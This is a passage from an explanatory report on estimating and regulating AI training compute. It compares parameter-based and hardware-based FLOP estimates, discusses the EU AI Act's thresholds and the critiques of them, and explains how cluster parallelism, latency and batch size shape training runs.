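The parameter formula has no term for the number of chips or the training time. The hardware formula multiplies the two, so doubling the chips and halving the time leaves the total unchanged at equal utilisation. Solving the hardware formula for time gives the *W*/*p* of the first section, adjusted for chips that run below their peak.

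### Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published more about its training than most developers do. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the parameter method:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For the hardware method, Meta reports using up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and 30.84 million chip-hours, which comes to about 78 days, or 6.8 million seconds, if all the chips ran throughout. An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion FLOP/s. Meta's figures for utilisation range from 38% to 43%, and with 41% the result is:

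16,384 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (6.8 × 10⁶) × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware estimate is about 19% higher, partly because of attention. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts the total at 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the calculation includes the length of the training texts, about 5% of which were very long. The rest of the gap probably comes from time when the chips were occupied but not training at 41% utilization. All of these figures put the model at about four times the EU threshold and well under California's.

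Here is what happens to the hardware estimate if the same training, on the same data, runs on a smaller or larger cluster:

| Chips | Utilisation | Days | Million chip-hours | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 41% | 314 | 30.8 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 16,384 | 41% | 78 | 30.8 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 65,536 | 41% | 20 | 30.8 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 65,536 | 30% | 27 | 42.1 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

The last row shows a large cluster whose chips spend more time waiting. The run takes longer and costs more, but the FLOP total is the same because the model needs the same arithmetic. A regulator who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 41% utilization would miss the extra waiting and estimate 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 37% too high.

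Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four inputs. Erben and colleagues cite a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, so a regulator who knows the other three inputs may still have a threefold uncertainty in the total.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Chips typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a provider who reports utilisation against one peak and multiplies by the other will get a FLOP count that is wrong by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally, whatever its format. They argue that, for a given FLOP total, the format makes only a marginal difference to model performance.

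### How far the estimates differ

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates from the database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The paired estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods agreed to within a factor of 2 even when some of the inputs were guesses.

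A factor of 1.4 is small when the next threshold is ten times higher, but it matters to a provider close to the threshold. If one of the two estimates is exactly right, the difference is also slightly more than the 30% error that the Commission's guidelines allow.

The study proposes that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the higher estimate is 1.4 times the lower one, each differs from the mean by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, so neither method has an advantage.

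The annex to the same study, meant as model guidance for providers, recommends the harmonic mean instead. The harmonic mean is lower than the geometric mean whenever the two estimates differ. For the average gap between estimates, the means differ by just over 1%, but that can determine whether a provider is above the threshold. A provider with estimates of 0.85 × 10²⁵ and 1.19 × 10²⁵ would be above it by the geometric mean (1.006 × 10²⁵) and below it by the harmonic mean (0.992 × 10²⁵). A regulator adopting the proposal would have to choose between the two means.

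Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method if only one method is to be used. It is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design or dataset size. Its main drawback is that it can't separate one computation from another on the same chips, so it suits a broad definition of training compute better than one with many exceptions. It also misses computation on somebody else's hardware, such as when a developer pays to use another company's model during training.

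### The case for counting the total

Heim and Koessler see training compute only as a first filter. They argue that measures that track risk better, such as capability tests and risk estimates, are too hard to obtain when a filter is needed.

Scaling laws, which are regularities found in experiments, link training compute to capability. As training compute grows, a language model gets steadily better at predicting text, which tends to come with better performance on other tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and their failures are more serious because people rely on them more.

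Total training compute is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts it to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Resistance to gaming is perhaps the most important criterion for the comparison with makespan, because a developer could stay under a threshold on training duration by using more chips, with little or no loss of capability.

Developers can calculate total training FLOP before training starts, because the parameter formula needs only the planned sizes of the model and its dataset. By contrast, capability can't be tested until there is a model, and the number of users is unknown until release.

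Outsiders can check total training FLOP, at least roughly, without seeing the developer's code or data. The total also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies and universities. Erben and colleagues quote an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million. A threshold in dollars would have much the same effect, but regulators would have to adjust it more often because computing gets cheaper every year, and they would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

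Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has a rough idea of its training compute three to twelve months ahead, when it plans the infrastructure, but can be confident only once it has committed the chips, a few days to a few weeks before the main run. They recommend notification at that point.

The duration of the run does matter for notification. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about three days. A provider who learns a few days before the run that its model will cross the threshold, and uses the full two weeks Article 52 allows, could finish training before the Commission is notified. With 4,000 of these chips, the run would take over ten weeks and the notice would arrive near the start.

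### Checking a declared figure

A provider who wants to avoid the extra duties could understate its training compute or fail to mention the run at all.

The simplest check on a declared figure is to compare the two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That seems generous, given that honest estimates usually agree within a factor of two. Suppose both methods put a model at 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its provider reports one estimate honestly and understates the other by a factor of four, the geometric mean drops to 0.95 × 10²⁵, which is under the threshold, and the gap is still well within the allowed factor of ten. A provider who understates both by the same factor shows no gap at all, and Erben and colleagues say the comparison can't detect fraudulent reporting. They suggest adding a third estimate based on the electricity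 used.

Cloud companies could supply an independent figure for a customer's FLOP. Their billing records give a ceiling (see the first section), and more detailed data on chip activity would narrow it down. This works less well when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider, and a determined developer could split a run between several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which is also a legal obstacle.

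The regulator could also estimate training compute from a model's performance. Epoch AI does this when developers publish too little for a direct estimate. It fits a curve relating benchmark scores to training compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate compute for the others. When Epoch tested the method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true value was 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With errors this large, the method could expose a provider who hides nine-tenths of a run, but not one who hides half.

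The JRC study's options for undeclared runs include identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of big clusters, and protection for employees who report violations.

Technical methods for verifying reported compute are still mostly proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had set up an independent technical way to do this. The most direct solution would be to count FLOP on the chip. H100s already have internal counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a tamper-resistant version, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

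### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. Cohere, the lab's parent company, which itself develops language models, summarised the critique for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The JRC study answers five of her objections.

Hooker mainly argues that compute has become an unreliable guide to capability, because better data, better algorithms and work done after the main training run can all improve a model without much extra computation. Cohere gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B even though Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters.

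The example is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times Epoch's figure of 7.2 × 10²³ for the small Llama 3 model. Llama 3 is also newer, and training methods improve over time. Still, the model with a fifth of the compute did better, which is hard to reconcile with using a compute threshold to identify capable models.

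The largest training run Epoch knows of is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that assessments did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Erben and colleagues largely concede the point about small models. They reply that the threshold need not catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can designate one individually. This is a fair reply for a filter, but relying on designation gives up one advantage of the filter, that it can apply before training. The Commission can designate a model only once it knows the model is unusually capable, which is normally after training.

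Hooker also objects that nobody has given a scientific reason for 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that any fixed number soon goes out of date. The JRC authors reply that a threshold should aim to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and that a permanent expert body should keep adjusting it. They recommend 10²⁶ for now, because 10²⁵ would capture many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

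That defence applies to a different rule from the one in force, because the AI Act sets a fixed threshold, which the Commission may change but had not changed by July 2026. Epoch estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 25-fold every two years.

Her complaint that thresholds overlook data quality and clever training methods has a similar answer, which is that the regulator should account for such improvements when adjusting the threshold. That could mean raising or lowering it. A regulator concerned with a particular capability should lower the threshold if models need less compute to reach that capability. A regulator with a small staff who wants to examine only the leading models should raise it, since more and more developers can afford runs of a given size. Erben and colleagues lean towards raising it, and Heim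 and Koessler give reasons for both.

Hooker argues that the rules don't specify how to measure compute for newer designs, such as models that use very low-precision numbers. The JRC authors reply that the hardware method works for any design, and they set out conventions for the parameter method. At least one of these conventions is a problem because it relies on energy use instead of a count of operations. For BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, they suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16, because the operations use about 38 times less energy.

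With a factor of 0.16, a BitNet model with as many parameters and training tokens as Llama 3.1 405B would come to about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold instead of nearly four times it. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to count all operations equally regardless of precision. Hooker seems right that the rules need to settle such cases explicitly.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

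Cohere also warned in its 2024 summary that probably no existing model met the thresholds. This may have been true of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but not of the 10²⁵ one. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries and stops in mid-2025. Two have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, which came out too late for the list, also has an estimate above 10²⁶. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes are below 10²⁵ FLOP, though it can't rule out that they reached it.

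There seems to be no public count for late 2026, and the true numbers are almost certainly higher. The published numbers are also uncertain, since only nine of the 33 entries have estimates that Epoch calls high-precision. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is "speculative", which in Epoch AI's *AI Models* database means that the true value could be up to 30 times higher or lower. Eight models have no figure, and Epoch includes them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

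Article 52 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. That list wouldn't match Epoch's exactly, since it would cover only general-purpose models on the EU market and could include some below the threshold.

Forecasts from 2025 give an idea of the growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, looked further ahead, to the end of 2028:

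| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU figure. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, close to the number the JRC authors think a regulator can usefully examine. But a developer planning a run couldn't be sure where the threshold would be when the run finished, because a competitor's larger model could raise it in the meantime.

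## How a training run is divided over a cluster and what limits its speed

The duration of a training run depends on how the chips divide the arithmetic among them, because thousands of chips have to work on the same model at once and keep exchanging results. Neither of the two FLOP formulas depends on this division.

### One training step

A language model learns in steps. In each step, the chips take a batch of text, typically millions of tokens in a large run, and do three things:

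1. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts each next token.
2. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and work out how each parameter should change to improve the predictions. The results are called gradients.
3. The chips use the gradients to update the parameters, and the next step starts from the new values.

Nearly all the arithmetic is multiplication of large matrices, which are tables of numbers. In the forward pass, one matrix holds a layer's parameters and the other holds activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. There are four main ways to share this out:

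| Kind of parallelism | What it divides | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch. Each copy of the model processes some of the tokens | Gradients | Once per step |
| Tensor | The parameter matrices inside each layer | Partial results of multiplications | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline | The stack of layers. Each stage holds some of them | Activations | Whenever tokens move to the next stage |
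| Expert | The "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model | Activations of the tokens sent to each expert, and the results | In every layer that has experts |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, argue that this list is complete for the matrix multiplications. A single multiplication can only be cut along the tokens or along the parameters, and separate multiplications can only go to different chips by layer or by expert. (They count splitting one long text between chips as a form of data parallelism.)

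Falcon-180B's developers combined the first three kinds on 4,096 chips. They trained 64 copies of the model, splitting each copy into 8 pipeline stages and each stage into 8 tensor slices.

Combining the gradients of *n* copies of a model with *N* parameters requires each copy to receive about 2*N*(*n* − 1)/*n* numbers per step. For Falcon that is 354 billion per copy, or 5.5 billion for each of the 64 chips that share a copy. Chips that hold tensor slices have to exchange results far more often, so developers link them with very fast connections, usually inside one server or rack.

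With 4,096 copies instead of 64, the total gradient traffic would have been 65 times as large, even if a single chip could have held the whole model. Traffic grows with the number of pieces in each kind of parallelism, while the number of chips is the product of those numbers. Combining several kinds in moderation therefore creates less traffic than dividing the run into many pieces with only one kind.

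### Two chains that cannot be divided

A layer needs the output of the layer before it. Pipeline parallelism puts the layers on different chips, but each token still has to go through them in order. The steps also form a chain, because each one starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Together, these two chains are the critical path of the run:

minimum duration = number of steps × minimum time per step.

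The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens in a batch. For the minimum time per step, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses a simplified model with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. After each multiplication the chips exchange results, and however little they send, this takes a certain minimum time, the latency. That gives

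minimum time per step = 4 × number of layers × latency.

(The backward pass also has multiplications that produce the parameters' own gradients, but the earlier layers don't have to wait for those.)

Suppose a run trains on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 405B did, in batches of 16 million tokens, with 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. It needs 975,000 steps of at least 4.3 milliseconds each, so the critical path is about 70 minutes. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B took about 78 days.

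Dividing Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours by its 70-minute critical path gives a parallelism (*W*/*D* in the first section) of about 26 million. Chen's rule of thumb implies that more than two million chips could share such a run before the critical path added much to its duration. This estimate is too optimistic because it includes the delay in starting each transfer but not the time needed to move the data, which usually slows a cluster down first.

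Larger batches reduce the number of sequential steps in training, but beyond the critical batch size, adding more data to each step saves few further steps.

### Where chip time is lost

Llama's chips ran at less than half their peak speed. Some of the loss in a run like this comes from the pipeline. With 8 stages, the last one is idle until the first tokens have passed through the other seven. If the whole batch moved through in one piece, only one stage would work at a time, and each would be idle for seven-eighths of the run.

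Developers therefore cut the batch into micro-batches that follow one another through the pipeline. Call the number of stages *p* (it meant processors before) and the number of micro-batches *m*. In each direction, a stage works for *m* time slots and waits for *p* − 1, so

idle time / busy time = (*p* − 1)/*m*.

With 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, each stage is idle for 7 slots and works for 32, so its idle time is 22% of its working time and 18% (7/39) of the total. With 128 micro-batches, idle time falls to 5.5% of working time. But a chip generally has to read its parameters from memory again for every micro-batch, and with very small micro-batches it spends more time reading than multiplying.

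The idle time can also be reduced without such small micro-batches by giving each stage several separate groups of layers, so that each micro-batch goes through the pipeline several times. With four rounds, the ratio for 32 micro-batches is 7/(4 × 32), again 5.5%, but the extra rounds require more communication. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe a schedule by Qi and colleagues that fills the gaps with multiplications whose results aren't needed immediately. It removes the idle time completely, but needs at least 2*p* − 1 micro-batches (15 in this example) and roughly twice the memory.

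Communication takes up chip time only when the chips have to stop for it. They can often send one set of results while computing the next. This overlap is harder to achieve in mixture-of-experts models, where tokens go back and forth between chips in every layer with experts. NVIDIA describes balancing the slowest messages in its own benchmark runs so that the chips don't have to wait for this traffic.

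The chips also have to wait for the slowest one. All the copies of the model must combine their gradients before any of them can start the next step, so if one chip out of 16,384 takes 10% longer to finish its share, the other 16,383 wait for it. The same delay occurs when one expert receives more tokens than the rest.

Finally, chip failures interrupt training. If a chip breaks down once in five years on average, a cluster of 16,384 has a failure every 2.7 hours, and one of 100,000 has a failure every 26 minutes. The usual remedy is to replace the chip, restart from the last saved copy of the model, and repeat the steps since then. Unlike a parameter estimate, a hardware estimate of training FLOP includes these repeated steps. Epoch AI regards failures as an engineering problem that sets no fundamental limit on the size of a run.

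### How large a run can get in three months

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how much compute a developer could put into a three-month run before moving data became the bottleneck. Testing this directly would take millions of chips, so they built a theoretical model. Its main assumptions are:

- The AI model is a stack of layers that only multiply matrices, since this is most of the arithmetic in current language models.
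- Developers use 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 to make the best use of a given amount of compute.
- The largest useful batch grows slowly, with the sixth root of training compute.
- The number of layers grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.27.
- The chips and networks are those of 2024, and experts share the tokens evenly.

Several of the simplifications are optimistic, so a real cluster would probably do worse than the model at the same size.

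Cutting the matrices too small creates the bottleneck. Multiplying two *d* × *d* matrices takes about 2*d*³ operations but moves only about 3*d*² numbers in and out of memory. Halving *d* reduces the arithmetic to an eighth but the memory traffic only to a quarter. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so it needs matrices with roughly 900 rows and columns to stay busy. Moving data between chips causes a similar problem.

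With 20 tokens per parameter, total training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, but the arithmetic in one step grows much more slowly. To finish a larger run in the same three months, a developer has to spread each step over more chips, and eventually each chip's share of the work becomes too small.

In the model, utilisation starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's article puts this point at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to an AI model with around 15 trillion parameters. Larger runs are still possible with more chips at lower utilisation, up to about 10³¹ FLOP. Beyond that, latency prevents a run from finishing in time, however many chips it uses.

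The upper limit follows from the two chains. A model with *N* parameters and 20*N* training tokens, in batches of *B* tokens, needs 20*N*/*B* steps. The run fits into the allotted time only if

(20*N*/*B*) × 4 × layers × latency ≤ time.

Epoch AI uses values of 120 layers, 9 microseconds, 4 million tokens per batch and three months. The largest possible *N* is then about 360 trillion parameters, which the article rounds up to 400 trillion. Training a model of that size requires 1.8 billion steps, which take the full 90 days at 4.3 milliseconds each. The parameter formula gives its training compute as 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

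This limit grows with the square of the time allowed, because the largest *N* is proportional to the time and FLOP grows with the square of *N*. Allowing six months instead of three would raise the limit fourfold, and allowing only one month would reduce it to a ninth. With no deadline, latency doesn't limit total FLOP.

Larger batches seem the most promising way to move both limits. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, which is faster than assumed in the model. With their formula, utilisation starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Models with fewer but wider layers would also help, although there is little research on how far developers can change the shape without making the model worse. Training on fewer tokens per parameter would reduce the number of steps, but would produce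 a less capable model for the same compute.

For better hardware to raise the limit on run size much, memory speed, network speed and latency would all have to improve together, and latency has improved the least since 2017. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections between chips might allow runs up to a hundred times larger. Faster arithmetic alone can lower the limit. The H100 reaches it at a smaller run size than the older A100 because its arithmetic sped up more than its connections did.

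These estimates are rough because the formula for the point where utilisation falls squares most of its inputs and raises one to the fourth power. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph claim accuracy only to within a factor of 10 or 100. Even so, the lower limit is unlikely to affect runs near today's thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which are a thousand and a hundred times below it.

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was closer to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from there, the largest runs will reach that level around the end of 2027.

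### Measured times

MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. The result is a makespan because it counts all the elapsed time until the model reaches that quality, regardless of what the chips are doing.

One of the models is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. MLCommons (2026) sets the target at a loss of 3.6 on text held back from training. A lower loss means better predictions.

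In the newest round, published on 16 November 2026, Nvidia ran this benchmark on its new Vera Rubin chips. Going from 256 chips to 1,024 cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) gives the 1,024-chip time as 4.14 minutes.

The cloud company CoreWeave tested larger clusters in the June round, using the previous generation of chips, the GB300. Its times are in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements by the companies that took part. From the times and the numbers of chips one can work out the rest:

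| Round and chip | Chips | Minutes | Speed-up | Chip-hours | Change in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November, Vera Rubin | 256 | 16 | 1 | 68 | – |
| November, Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 3.9 | 71 | +3% |
| June, GB300 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 1 | 189 | – |
| June, GB300 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.8 | 211 | +12% |
| June, GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 2.7 | 276 | +46% |

(The speed-ups and changes are relative to the smallest cluster in the same series.)

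Up to 1,024 chips, adding more speeds up training with almost no increase in chip-hours. CoreWeave describes its own scaling as "near-linear", but that overstates the gain from the second doubling. Doubling the number of chips from 4,096 made training 1.5 times as fast, so the job used 31% more chip-hours. In the same round, Cisco reports that its clusters kept 76–80% efficiency when the number of chips doubled, so the same result took 25–32% more chip-hours.

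The number of chip-hours also depends on the type of chip. On 1,024 GB300s, the November benchmark took 8.03 minutes, or 137 chip-hours, nearly twice as many as on the same number of Vera Rubins. A limit in chip-hours would therefore have to specify the type of chip.

Some of the extra chip-hours may go to extra arithmetic rather than waiting. Larger clusters tend to use larger batches, and a model may then need more training data to reach the same loss. Training settings can also greatly change how long a run takes. The computer maker HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark's target on a single rack of 72 GB300 chips, in a division of the benchmark that allows changes to the training method. The first run took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the size of the updates gradually increases, reduced this to 158 minutes, and smaller batches reduced it to 50.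 HPE used the same machine each time and says energy use also fell tenfold.

A benchmark run is also very short. CoreWeave's 4,096 GB300s reached the Llama 3.1 405B target in 9.77 minutes, while Meta's full training run took months. Chip failures repeatedly interrupt long runs but have little effect on a result like CoreWeave's.

### How long frontier runs take

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a model trained on 8 chips for 12 hours. Seven years later, Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 2,000 times as many chips for about 150 times as long.

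Epoch AI says that training runs rarely last longer than six months. By then the hardware and training methods are going out of date, and no developer wants to release a model that is already behind its competitors.

The developers of the leading models of 2026 don't seem to have published how long their training runs took or how many chips they used. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* mentions runs of weeks or months on hundreds of thousands of chips, but doesn't name any of those runs.

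The six-month limit gives a rough minimum cluster size. At 40% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 146 days on 100,000 H100s, and finishing it within six months would take at least 80,000. At the same utilisation, a developer needs about 16,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in six months and about 1,600 to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

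## When equal FLOP totals produce different models

A larger cluster can finish a training run sooner by using larger batches, because the run then needs fewer sequential steps. Neither formula for training FLOP includes the batch size. A run on 15.6 trillion tokens has the same FLOP total with batches of 4 million tokens as with batches of 400 million, but the larger batches would probably produce a worse model.

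The number of chips does not by itself change the resulting model. If 64 copies of a model share a batch and combine their gradients at every step, they produce the same model as a single copy processing the whole batch, apart from rounding. The model changes when the developer enlarges the batch to keep more chips busy, or lets the copies train separately for a while.

### Fewer steps for more data

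The gradient from one batch estimates the gradient over all the training data. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch improves it enough that the model needs about half as many steps. With a very large batch the estimate is already nearly exact, so doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic in each step but barely reduces the number of steps.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula. For a model trained to a fixed level of performance,

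(*S*/*S*min − 1)(*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1,

where *S* is the number of steps and *E* the number of examples processed. *S*min is the smallest number of steps that can reach that level, which takes enormous batches. *E*min is the smallest number of examples, which takes tiny ones. The critical batch size is *E*min/*S*min.

If a run takes twice the minimum number of steps, the first bracket is 1, so the second is also 1 and the run needs twice the minimum number of examples. If it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps, the brackets are 0.1 and 10, and it needs eleven times the minimum number of examples.

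| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Steps ÷ minimum | Examples ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

For a given model, FLOP is proportional to the number of examples, so the last column also measures FLOP. Raising the batch size from the critical size to ten times that cuts the number of steps by 45% and multiplies the FLOP by 5.5. If the FLOP total is fixed instead, the run has to stop early. At ten times the critical batch size, the run produces a model that small batches could have produced with an eleventh of the FLOP.

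McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image recognition, video games and other tasks. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a simple image model to probably more than 10 million observations for the game Dota 2. It typically grew at least tenfold during training. Their only language model was a single-layer LSTM, an older design than the transformer.

### Tests on today's kind of language model

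Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. They define the critical batch size as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than it would at the best batch size. The 2018 definition sets the extra data at 100%, so it gives a critical batch size about five times as high for the same model.

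They found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size. By their fitted formulas, a model with eight times the parameters has a critical batch size only 20% larger if the data stays the same, and 2.7 times as large if the data grows in proportion to the model. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, also found that the critical batch size grows with data and is independent of model size.

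*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) restates the result of Zhang and colleagues in tokens:

critical batch size = 22.91 × *D*^0.47,

where *D* is the number of training tokens. For 152 billion tokens, the longest run in that paper, this gives about 4 million tokens per batch. A run with four times the data can use batches almost twice as large for the same 20% overhead, so it needs only about twice as many steps.

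Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They defined it as the largest batch that keeps the loss within 0.01 of what smaller batches reach. They took saved copies of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, from various points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes. The critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models.

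They then trained OLMo 1B in three ways on the same 608 billion tokens, followed by a "mid-training" phase of 50 billion more in which the size of the updates falls to zero:

| Batch size (million tokens) | Steps saved | Final loss | Error on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | – | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 16.8 | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |
| Growing from 4.2 to 16.8 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |

(Lower is better in the last two columns. The error is the loss on correct answers, in bits per byte.)

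A difference in loss is hard to interpret until it is converted into compute. One way to do this is with a scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658,

where *N* is the number of parameters. For a run of this length, removing about 5% of the data raises the loss by 0.002. Using batches four times as large therefore cost OLMo 1B the equivalent of about 5% of its training FLOP. This is a rough figure, since the law comes from other models and other data. The difference may also be partly noise, because the large-batch model was ahead before mid-training. On the test questions its disadvantage was bigger, at nearly 2%, and the model with small batches throughout did best.

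*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a similarly small effect. For a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens, the best achievable loss varied by no more than 0.001 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 when batches of 2 million were included. By the same scaling law, a loss difference of 0.004 is equivalent to changing the amount of training data by about 2%.

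### The best batch size isn't the smallest

The 2018 formula implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data, but recent experiments contradict this.

In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters, using batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. They kept the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, constant after a short warm-up, as many developers now do for most of a run. Early on, the small batches needed less data to reach a given loss, as the formula predicts, but later the larger batches needed less. The most data-efficient batch size also grew as the loss fell. In a test on a larger model, raising the batch size in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower loss than keeping it at 4 million.

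Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaces the data term of the scaling law with two terms, one for the batch size *M* in tokens and one for the number of steps *K*:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*M*^β + *C*/*K*^γ.

*E* is now a constant, the loss that no amount of training can remove, and α, β and γ are fitted exponents. For a fixed amount of data, *M* × *K* is fixed. Very small batches make the *M* term large, and very large ones make the *K* term large by leaving too few steps, so the best batch size is in between. When fitted to 246 results from another group's training runs, the formula gives a best batch size of 0.667 × *D*^0.566 tokens.

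Schaipp also estimates, as a rule of thumb, that the largest batch size that wastes at most 5% of compute is four times the smallest. If the best size is in the middle of that range, a developer can double it and halve the number of steps while wasting about 5% of compute.

Processing more data in parallel improves the model trained with a given FLOP total, up to the best batch size. The total starts to overstate how good the model is only beyond that size.

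### Copies that rarely synchronise

In standard training, the copies exchange gradients at every step, which is difficult when the chips are in data centres with slow connections between them. DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets each copy train by itself for a number of steps, often 30. The copies then average their parameter changes, apply the average to a shared model, and continue from there.

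When copies train independently between exchanges, the number of copies affects the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) notes that, unlike in standard training, runs with different numbers of copies aren't mathematically equivalent.

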